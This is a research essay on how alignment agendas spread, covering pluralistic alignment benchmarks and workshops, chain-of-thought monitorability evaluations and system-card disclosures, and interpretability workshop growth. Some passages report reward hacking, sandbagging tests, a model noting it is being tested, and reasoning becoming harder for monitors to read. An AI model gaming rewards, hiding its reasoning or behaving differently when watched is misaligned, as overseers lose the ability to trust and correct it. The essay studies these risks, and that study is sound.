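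A steerable model receives a perspective along with the question and must base its answer on that perspective. If a user tells it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should reason from that priority throughout and will probably recommend exemptions. A different answer does not prove that steering worked, because the model may have switched to a stereotype of what disabled people want.

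Under distributional pluralism, if 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% want no change, a model asked the same question many times should give those answers in about those proportions. This is useful for testing a survey on simulated respondents, but much less useful to a resident who asks once and gets one of the three views at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism.

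Wu and Bodhwani point out that the definitions leave open whose answers count. If a city consists of two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour option A, a model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% for the whole city while badly misrepresenting both groups. The two authors therefore want anyone who claims pluralism to name a population as well as one of the three objectives.

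### Three kinds of benchmark and one finding

The Roadmap also proposes three kinds of benchmark. One of them, the multi-objective benchmark, reports separate scores for goals that may conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so many models can tie for first place.

A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can shift between goals on request. The tester chooses several ways of weighting the goals, steers the model toward each, and adds up its scores. A model that does very well under one weighting but can't move away from it loses points on the others.

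The jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen panel would rate an answer, then combines the ratings with a welfare function. Suppose three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first answer scores higher on a plain average, by 6.3 to 6, but the second scores higher if only the lowest rating counts, by 6 to 1. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula with a single parameter that moves smoothly between these two rules, so a benchmark's designers have to choose openly how much inequality they will accept.

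They also compared language models before and after alignment training, using survey questions that people in Japan, the United States and Germany had answered, along with a personality questionnaire. They measured the difference between the models' answers and people's answers with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After training, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Google's Gemma 7B, and the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2. GPT-3 moved closer to human answers on the personality questionnaire, but they could not confirm that its two versions were a before-and-after pair.

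This was a small test, and Sorensen and colleagues called for larger ones. But it gave other researchers something specific to check, the claim that alignment training makes models less representative of the range of human opinion. ICML accepted the paper as *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* in the first year of its position track.

### Who organised the workshops

The first workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2024, ten months after the preprint. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page names nine organisers, only one of whom, Mitchell Gordon of MIT, co-wrote the Roadmap. Of the 42 papers listed on the page, four share an author with the Roadmap. The list omits at least one accepted paper, so the proportion is approximate, but most of the work presented at the workshop clearly came from other people.

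Some workshop contributors had been working on the subject before it had that name. The Roadmap cites Conor Hayes on reinforcement learning with several objectives and Aviv Ovadya on democratic control of AI, and both had papers at the workshop. The new label brought existing lines of work together, much as *Concrete Problems* had done for safe exploration.

The organisers set the second workshop for 11 July 2026, at ICML in Seoul. ICML lists it as the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, so the series consists of two meetings nineteen months apart. According to the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic AI* (2026) page, it again had nine organisers, four of whom had also organised the first. The committee included two Roadmap authors, Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, which slightly increased the founding group's presence. Gordon returned as an invited speaker. The organisers required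 each paper to supply a reviewer, citing a high volume of submissions.

Comparing names understates how closely connected some of these people were. Four of the nine organisers in 2026 worked at the University of Washington, as Sorensen did. One of the four, Amy Zhang, helped organise both workshops but did not co-write the Roadmap. However, she had developed a pluralistic alignment method with Chan Young Park, who had developed another with Sorensen and the Roadmap's senior author, Yejin Choi. The other five organisers came from Carnegie Mellon, Penn State, Minnesota and two universities in Seoul. The agenda therefore drew followers from outside the founding group, but the University of Washington remained its main base.

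Workshops under other names are better evidence that the idea spread. PANDORA's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a meeting on pluralistic AI in Budapest in October, at a large conference on language processing. MAPS (2026), a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, dealt with systems that handle images as well as text. The Roadmap doesn't account for all of this. Language researchers who keep annotators' disagreements instead of averaging them held their own workshop in 2022, and PANDORA's *About the Workshop* (2026) describes its subject in much the same terms.

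The fourth workshop of 2026 was for AACL, the Asia-Pacific conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the call for papers from ACL (2026) gave the date as 10 November. The workshop included a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data (PlurVA-LLM, *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs*, 2026). Each team had to build one system that takes a scenario and a country and gives the response that best fits that country's data (PlurVA-LLM, *Shared Task on Pluralistic Value Alignment Across China, Indonesia, and Sri Lanka*). PlurVA-LLM's *Registration and Leaderboard* page lists 4,000 Chinese items, 1,834 Indonesian items based on the five principles of the state ideology, Pancasila, and 1,000 Sri Lankan items in Sinhala.

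The shared task tests steerable pluralism, with countries as the perspectives. But each Chinese question has one correct answer, and the Indonesian ones are scored against a consensus, so a system could win by learning a single norm for each country without representing any disagreement within it. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this problem in work on cultural alignment generally. The task brought the agenda's name to a new region but left out much of the disagreement that Sorensen and colleagues had set out to preserve.

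### What researchers did with the definitions

By 2026 the three definitions had become standard. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to introduce pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 70 works on or close to pluralistic alignment, 29 of which named both an objective and a real population. Since one paper can pursue several objectives, they made 38 assignments: 18 to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable and four to Overton. They caution that these figures describe only their sample.

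Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues believed nobody had explored before, attracted less work than the two older ideas the paper had renamed. The need for new data is probably a large part of the reason. Researchers studying the older two could use opinion surveys that already recorded what different groups thought, but to test Overton pluralism they first had to establish which views on a question were reasonable.

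Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) applied all three definitions to health in *VITAL*. They assembled about 18,800 items from existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas, including the Washington group's data. One item is about deciding not to get vaccinated, and it has three relevant values: health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. An Overton answer should address all three. A separate language model checks each sentence of the answer for these values, and the score is the percentage covered.

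They used the benchmark to test Modular Pluralism, a method that Sorensen, Choi and others published in 2024. In this method, several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community, comment on the question, and a main model summarises their comments. The simplest alternative was a prompt telling the main model to be pluralistic. The prompt covered more values than Modular Pluralism for all eight models that had gone through alignment training. With Gemma 7B, for example, the prompt covered 40.6% and Modular Pluralism 22.2%. The prompt also covered more values for six of the eight unaligned versions of these models.

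Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a longer answer has more chances to mention a value. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average with the prompt and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. Shetty and colleagues noticed the bias and also had people compare 100 pairs of answers. The human judges did not clearly prefer Modular Pluralism either, though they judged it more favorably than GPT-4 did. The prompt's advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than the coverage figures suggest.

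Modular Pluralism did relatively better on distributional pluralism, where unaligned models with no special instructions often came closest to the survey answers. The Roadmap's hypothesis would predict this result, which came from a group with no Roadmap authors.

Answer length became a problem again when researchers tried to train a model for Overton pluralism directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) had a model write several answers to each prompt and rewarded the ones that scored above the group's average. Most of the reward was for coverage, the share of a reference list of perspectives that the answer matched. When they rewarded coverage without also rewarding distinct perspectives, the answers kept getting longer, which they describe as reward hacking. The answers stopped getting longer when they added a smaller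 reward for distinctness.

They then compared their training with prompting and with Modular Pluralism on OP-V2, a test set made from the same source as their training data, and OP-Bench, an outside benchmark. Higher scores are better on both.

| System | OP-V2 | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a pluralism prompt | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
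| GPT-5.4 with a pluralism prompt | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained model beats the far larger GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on OP-V2 but falls slightly behind it on OP-Bench. This is probably because the reference perspectives in OP-V2 come from the Washington group's dataset, where a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them, so training taught the small model what that kind of list looks like. The trained model still beats its own prompted version on OP-Bench. Overton training therefore does seem to help small models, but the evidence that it beats simply prompting a strong model is weak.

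Two of the three authors, Seongho Son and Ilija Bogunovic, also had a paper at the 2024 workshop. A count of workshop papers can't identify followers who, like them, were still working on the problem more than a year later.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), a paper at the second workshop, extended steerable pluralism from people to organisations. Weller and Barkett used 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial to estimate how much weight the court gives to each feature of a case. They then did the same for ten language models' decisions on the same cases. On a scale where 1 means the same weights as the court and −1 means opposite ones, the models scored from −0.21 to 0.84. Telling the lowest-scoring model about the court's weights raised its score by 0.91.

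Weller and Barkett's other example was a set of past consumer credit decisions by a German lender. The lender gave nearly as much weight to foreign-worker status, and to a variable combining sex with marital status, as to legitimate factors such as time in employment. A model that faithfully copied this policy would satisfy the definition of steerable pluralism but also discriminate. They concluded that someone has to decide which policies deserve to be copied.

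### Kasirzadeh's warning

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, had raised the more general problem at the first workshop. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates two levels of choice. First-order choices are about which values a system should reflect and how its developers define and measure them. Second-order choices are about who has the authority to make those first-order choices, and by what process. She argues that ignoring the second level can lead to "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial variety hides an approach that still serves one set of values.

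In the car-free streets example, a company could train its model to present three views chosen by its own staff. The model would look pluralistic, even though residents had no say in which views counted as reasonable. Kasirzadeh proposes that developers publish "value cards" documenting their choices. She also denies that there is one correct way to implement pluralism, since insisting on one would contradict pluralism. A NeurIPS paper from the same year, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, makes a similar charge more strongly, calling existing pluralistic and collective efforts "democratically suspect".

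There is some reason to think the worry is practical. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed its training method made them value-aligned, without any independent evaluation of the method. Calling a model "pluralistic" could presumably help sell it in the same way.

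Sorensen and colleagues had already partly conceded the point. They wrote that they did not aim to settle whom or what to align to, and asked for continued discussion of that question. This leaves the second level open. The organisers of the 2026 workshop invited Kasirzadeh to speak, so they at least took the criticism seriously.

Wu and Bodhwani come closest to a practical answer by proposing a minimum standard for reporting results. Researchers would state which kind of pluralism they claim, whose judgements define success, how they sampled those people, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim. This would make much value-washing easier to spot, because readers could see that a company's employees had chosen the three views, though it would not establish whether the employees had any right to choose them.

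Smart and colleagues make a different objection, that pluralistic alignment still rests on the same economic picture of people as maximisers of utility. They reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% never define values and 82% use preferences as a substitute. These figures only weakly support the objection. The sample stops at 2024 and consists of papers that cite four standard works, most of them on RLHF. The reviewers also agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treats value as one thing or many.

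The objection applies to the jury-pluralistic benchmark, which puts everyone's ratings on a common scale and maximises a welfare function. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. But the objection is a poor fit for Overton pluralism, which requires a model to lay out the reasonable answers but not to rank them.

### Companies and plural values

Several companies had worked on plural values before the Roadmap. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model to write consensus statements, which users preferred to statements written by individuals. In the same period Twitter's Community Notes moderated misinformation by looking for agreement between users who usually disagree. Sorensen and colleagues cite both as examples of what a jury-pluralistic approach could offer, so in these cases the companies influenced the agenda.

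Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to help write the principles for training a model, also seems to have arisen separately. None of its 2024 paper's seven authors co-wrote the Roadmap. In her October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh grouped "collective alignment", "democratic alignment" and "pluralistic alignment" as names for efforts that share a vision. She also said that such papers show little concern for safety questions, which may limit the agenda's appeal to companies' safety teams.

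The common vision covers two different activities. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish procedural pluralism, which concerns how developers make a model, from behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values it expresses in use. A public-input exercise is procedural, and its participants might agree on principles that lead the model to give everybody the same answer about car-free streets. A company could therefore consult thousands of people without adopting any of the Roadmap's three definitions.

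Commercial products also work against pluralism. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies optimise their systems for scale, consistency and ease of use, which favours one coherent pattern of response unless an institution commits to preserving differences. A customer-support system that gives three reasonable answers about the refund policy is worse than one that gives the right answer.

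Company researchers take part in the agenda. The 2026 workshop listed panellists from Google and Google DeepMind and a speaker from Microsoft Research Asia. Wu and Bodhwani work at Amazon, although they state that their survey is unrelated to their jobs. This shows that individual researchers are interested, which is much weaker than labs adopting the agenda.

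## How did chain-of-thought monitorability reach company system cards?

Pluralistic alignment began mostly in universities, and company researchers joined later, but staff of the leading AI companies helped write the founding position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. The paper included three requests to those companies.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a word or part of a word. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model has written. When a problem needs more successive steps than one pass through the stack allows, the model therefore has to write some of them down, much as a person doing long multiplication needs paper. A human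 or AI monitor can then read those steps.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons why a model's chain of thought may be revealing. The model has to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones, which helps monitors but isn't guaranteed. Developers also reward these models mainly for correct final answers, so there has been little direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

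Changes in training or architecture could end chain-of-thought monitorability. If a developer rewards chains of thought for being short or inoffensive, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English. A new architecture could let a model reason at length internally while writing little or nothing.

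### Three requests and 41 authors

Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to build evaluations that show when a chain of thought is monitorable enough, and to converge on standard ones. They said that once credible evaluations existed, developers should publish the results in system cards, along with the methods and limitations. They also wanted developers to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier saved version.

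Outsiders can check the first two requests fairly easily, but the third is much harder to check because Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score and wanted companies to weigh monitorability against other evidence about risk. They accepted that a company might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in alignment.

Google DeepMind employed eleven of the 41 authors, OpenAI six and Anthropic five, just over half in total. Each company employed one of the three senior authors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did six people from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Most of the others came from safety organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The authors wrote as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

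*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had offered questions that any machine-learning researcher could work on. Korbak and colleagues also listed research questions, but they made requests that only a handful of companies needed to act on, and some people with influence over those companies' decisions had already signed the paper. Research on this agenda also depends on company adoption more than research on most agendas does, because outsiders often can't see a commercial model's full chain of thought.

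### Building the evaluations

Korbak and colleagues suggested evaluating how readable a model's chain of thought is, how much the model can do without one, whether altering the chain of thought changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in a test environment.

Google DeepMind published two measures, legibility and coverage, in October 2025, three months after the position paper. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Legibility is close to the first suggestion on the list.

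Two months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the largest set of evaluations, with 13 evaluations in three groups across 24 test environments. It defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour.

| Type | What the tester does | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes one thing in the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
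| Process | Chooses a task with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that needs a certain theorem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Chooses a task where a property of the result is measurable, such as whether code cheats its tests | Whether the result has that property |

The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model it watches, so a company could raise it by using a more capable monitor.

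OpenAI found that a monitor reading the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability did not fall much during two of the company's large reinforcement-learning runs, though that is a small sample. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

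OpenAI's researchers also compared models of different sizes. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. They called the extra cost of using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". This is useful for the third request, since a company can estimate that cost before deciding which model to use. But the researchers had trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

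For comparison, OpenAI used three outside models whose full chains of thought it could read: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already about ten months old.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. By then two companies had built evaluations, which was a good start on the first request, but developers had not agreed on a standard.

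### A correction and a pledge

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets that April, with code for computing the score. They left out evaluations that used private or restricted data. They wanted other developers to be able to report the same measure, which is what the position paper had meant by converging on standard evaluations.

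They also corrected a flaw in the intervention tests. The tester runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and estimates the effect as

TE = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of runs that show the behaviour of interest with the change, and p₀ is the share without it. The original method kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero. But when a change has no real effect, chance alone puts about half of the estimates above zero. The monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist.

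For each problem, the new method uses 18 of the 30 runs on each side to test whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, a conventional test for ruling out chance. If the method used the same runs for both steps, the lucky results that helped a problem pass the test would also affect its score.

The correction removed an alarming result from OpenAI's original tests, in which monitorability fell late in a training run when measured on an evaluation of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Under the new method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report any score, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and there was little for the monitor to detect. A company that had used the original figures to choose an earlier version of the model, as the position paper suggested, would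 have based its choice on noise.

Guan and colleagues also pledged that OpenAI would report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. They added results to the existing cards for four models, going back to o3. These steps substantially answered the second request, nine months after the position paper.

However, the pledge lasts only as long as chain-of-thought monitorability remains an important layer in OpenAI's safety strategy. Korbak and colleagues had also allowed companies to stop reporting, but only if the evaluations demonstrably lacked safety value for their uses. OpenAI's condition is looser because the company decides its own strategy.

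### What the companies disclose

At ICML in July 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four indicators that companies should report. Naturalness and faithfulness concern the quality of the chain of thought, while detection and uplift concern how well monitoring works. Uplift presumably means how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. The paper also proposed that companies give outside testers access to the chain-of-thought text.

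An audit in the same paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four indicators. Each indicator was reported by at least one of them, so reporting it was feasible for at least one company. All three companies fell short of the full set despite having staff among the position paper's senior authors.

The audit may not reflect OpenAI's April pledge, since papers at a July conference are usually finished months earlier. OpenAI's later cards probably cover more of the list. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable public model, includes detection scores and compares monitors with and without access to the chain of thought. Its intervention tests are relevant to faithfulness. The closest material on naturalness came from AISI, an outside evaluator.

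Outside evaluators still had uneven access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had three days to test the model and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

### When the score fell

On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). The reported technique, recurrent depth, passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes its next token. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported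 similar worries from others, along with Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

Pachocki replied that the longest chain of successive computations in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Pachocki accepted that monitoring was becoming harder but denied that the architecture was the reason.

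OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its system card reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short statement that accompanied the launch, also listed the decline as the fifth of seven main points. The April pledge already covered this result, so the dispute two days earlier can't be the main reason OpenAI reported it.

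Astra's average score was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most chain-of-thought lengths, mostly because Astra's chains were shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap narrowed with longer chains but persisted in two environments. A monitor that saw everything also did worse overall on Astra, while one that saw only actions did better.

Some of the smaller differences mean very little. On one test at medium effort, Astra's better score for action-only monitoring came mostly from two cases that the monitor had missed with GPT-5.6 Sol. In another comparison on that test, OpenAI checked the monitor's misses by hand and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. These problems suggest that the evaluations are immature, though the overall decline doesn't depend on one or two environments.

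AISI's separate tests in the card support the same conclusion. The institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. This is the second kind of evaluation that the position paper had suggested. AISI warned that the Astra figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

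AISI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. High controllability makes the chain of thought less trustworthy as evidence. Astra followed the instructions in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Only six months earlier, the company had published a reassuring finding about controllability, titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but noted a compressed style and more unclear phrases. AISI ran out of time to test longer tasks with tools and made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall.

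OpenAI released the model despite the decline because, in its alignment tests, Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor. It also extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. Korbak and colleagues had allowed for this kind of trade-off, so it is hard to say that OpenAI ignored their third request.

Still, the alignment results were a weaker reason for release than they may look. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had so little time, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI's own tests were separate and larger, but the company acknowledged a similar limitation. Reading a model's chain of thought is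 one of the better ways to find out whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test, so good alignment scores are harder to trust when the chain of thought becomes less readable.

OpenAI said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It did not give the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a later model has crossed it.

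### The record by December 2026

OpenAI's next study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), examined how stages of a model's development affect two rough indicators of monitorability: what the model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable. The architecture result makes the critics' general worry look reasonable, though it doesn't refute what Pachocki said about Astra.

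Monitorability also became an established subject in government. In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, which described how oversight of AI could erode, based on 25 interviews with experts, some of them at AI companies. The institute then used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI called monitorability a priority research area in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

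AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. By then, the agenda had gained evaluations, a place in system cards and a government programme, but monitorability, the property it was meant to preserve, was getting weaker.

### Did the paper cause the adoption?

OpenAI was working on chain-of-thought monitoring before the position paper appeared. Bowen Baker, the paper's senior author from OpenAI, had led work at the company on monitoring reasoning models in March 2025. Korbak and colleagues cited that work to support two of their central points, that reading a chain of thought can catch more misbehaviour than watching actions alone and that training directly on the chain of thought can make it less faithful. In September 2026, Pachocki said that OpenAI had tried to preserve and use this kind of monitoring since its first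 reasoning models. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the March work supports his claim for at least the four months before the paper.

The position paper therefore didn't give OpenAI the idea. It more plausibly explains why the company published its results, because a company can monitor its models without publishing what it finds. The timing fits, since *Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared on 15 July 2025, the evaluations followed in December and the pledge in April 2026. But Baker and Pachocki signed both the position paper, which asked for the disclosure, and the April post containing the pledge. They might have helped OpenAI disclose its results even without the paper.

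Regulation is another possible cause. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the EU's code of practice turns the kind of report the position paper requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A company that already has to prepare such a report for a regulator has less to lose by publishing a version of it.

The paper's clearest separate effect was on the argument about Astra. The day before the launch, *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) quoted it against OpenAI, though Marcus had not co-written it. Constantin pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute had. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed a request for developers to evaluate and report monitorability, so critics could judge OpenAI by a standard its chief scientist had endorsed. This probably made silence more embarrassing for the company, though it had already promised to report.

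Adoption by a company with no authors on the paper would be much better evidence that the agenda had spread on its merits. OpenAI's release of the datasets makes such adoption easier to do and to notice. There is already some sign of the agenda spreading this way among researchers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, December 2026) described an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. When tested on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, it improved monitorability in all three. Bakker, Anwar and their two co-authors had not signed the position paper.

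## Do workshops win followers or gather existing ones?

Chain-of-thought monitorability could spread through a handful of companies because only they needed to act. Most agendas need many more people, and a workshop at a large machine-learning conference is an obvious place to look for them. Workshops are also the closest equivalent in alignment to the recruiting places in Frickel and Gross's theory. But high attendance could mean either that a workshop persuaded newcomers to take up the agenda or that it brought together people who would have worked on it anyway.

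### How a workshop gets onto the programme

A workshop starts as a short proposal to a conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that proposers had three pages to describe the theme and two to describe the organisers. The chairs recruited 189 reviewers, obtained at least two reviews for nearly all of the 204 proposals, and accepted 56 (27%).

Reviews were only part of the decision. Salim and colleagues also wanted a balance between research areas and between theory and applications, so proposals in popular areas faced stiffer competition. They received many strong proposals on large language models and could not accept them all. NeurIPS (2025) told the next year's proposers that the chairs decide by consensus and judgement, not just by adding up the reviewers' scores.

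An agenda's absence from the NeurIPS workshop list is weak evidence about its following. The 2024 list includes a Pluralistic Alignment workshop but none with "mechanistic interpretability" in its name, although mechanistic interpretability was a much larger agenda. ICML had already hosted a workshop on it that summer, and the NeurIPS list includes a broader one called Interpretable AI.

Workshop slots have since become harder to win, although there are also more of them. For its December 2026 meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102, or 22%. ICLR, another leading conference, received 122 proposals for 2025, about a fifth more than the year before, and added a second day to double the number of workshops it could hold. This added capacity probably explains some of the recent growth in alignment workshops.

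In the NeurIPS (2025) timetable, organisers learned on 4 July that their workshop had been accepted, the suggested deadline for papers was 22 August, and authors had to have an answer by 22 September. The seven weeks between acceptance and the paper deadline are enough to write up a nearly finished project, but hardly enough for someone new to a subject to learn it and produce a result, so a call for papers on this schedule mostly draws papers from people already working on the subject.

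Workshops review papers more lightly than the main conference does, and authors can usually submit a fuller version elsewhere later. This makes it easy for a curious outsider to try a new subject, so a submission is weak evidence of commitment. Anyone who adds workshop papers to conference papers may also count the same project twice.

Some workshops invite people instead of calling for papers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs alignment workshops this way. Attendance depends on whom the organisers invited and who accepted, so it is a poor measure of an agenda's popularity. But invitations may recruit new people better than calls for papers do. An organiser can invite a professor who has never written about alignment, and so would have no paper to submit, and seat them next to people who work on little else.

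### Mechanistic interpretability before its first workshop

Mechanistic interpretability had no workshop of its own at a major conference for its first four years. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began a series of articles called Circuits in the online journal *Distill*. They studied a neural network that classifies photographs and argued that people could understand it piece by piece. For example, a unit that responded to cars took its input from units that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies, and it responded more strongly when the windows were above the wheels. They called such a group of connected units a circuit and suggested that similar circuits would appear in other networks.

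In some respects the series worked like a position paper. It gave the subject a vocabulary and made a bold general claim, based on a few worked examples, that others could check on other networks. In December 2021 a team at Anthropic, which Olah had co-founded, began a second series, on the transformers behind language models.

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML in July 2024, received 143 submissions. The agenda already had a following by then, as the genealogy's interpretability query returned 125 arXiv papers from 2023. People submitted their papers before the workshop took place, so most had already come to the agenda through the articles, the companies, the forums or a supervisor.

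Interpretability did nearly all of its catching up with the rest of the field in 2025, the year after its first workshop, as one would expect if the workshop had won followers. But tools also improved that year, mentoring programmes expanded and coding assistants became more capable, which makes the later record harder to interpret.

A workshop can also raise the paper count without recruiting anybody, because its deadline makes people finish papers. The second edition, at NeurIPS in December 2025, received 320 submissions. The number of arXiv papers matching the query rose by 400 that year, to 657. If half of the submissions were also posted to arXiv and matched the query, they would account for 160 of the 657. Some of those would have appeared without the workshop, but it is unclear how many.

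### What 801 submissions count

The third edition, at ICML in July 2026, received 801 submissions, two and a half times as many as the edition seven months earlier. Submissions rose even though some teams had by then turned away from sparse autoencoders, which had until recently been the agenda's most popular method.

Acceptances became harder to compare between editions because a paper could now be accepted without its authors meeting anyone at the workshop. The venue had room for about 200 posters, and the programme chairs accepted the overflow as virtual posters rather than reject good papers only for lack of space.

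The chairs also couldn't understand many abstracts even after three readings. They ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, the detector that the NeurIPS position track had used, and found that machine-written text had become more common with each edition. They also checked every bibliography for invented references. They then read the flagged papers themselves and rejected 59 without review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the citations were egregiously fabricated.

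Prolific individuals explain only a small part of the growth in submissions. Submissions grew 5.6 times between 2024 and 2026, while the number of different first authors grew about five times, from just under 140 to between 675 and 725. The share of submissions from people who were first author of more than one rose from about 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, or about 152 papers. Each of these people was first author of between two and six papers in 2026, so there were between 25 and 76 of them. The other first authors that year had one paper each.

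A first author's name now tells us less about who will keep working on a subject. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions (about 13 papers) to 24% (about 190), and these papers contained more machine-written text than average. Someone who spends a weekend getting an AI agent to write an interpretability paper is listed as first author, just like a doctoral student who spends a year on one, but the student is more likely to be working on the subject the next year. The trend extends beyond interpretability. Single-author papers at the machine-learning journal TMLR rose thirteenfold within a year, and the journal responded with a quota on submissions per author.

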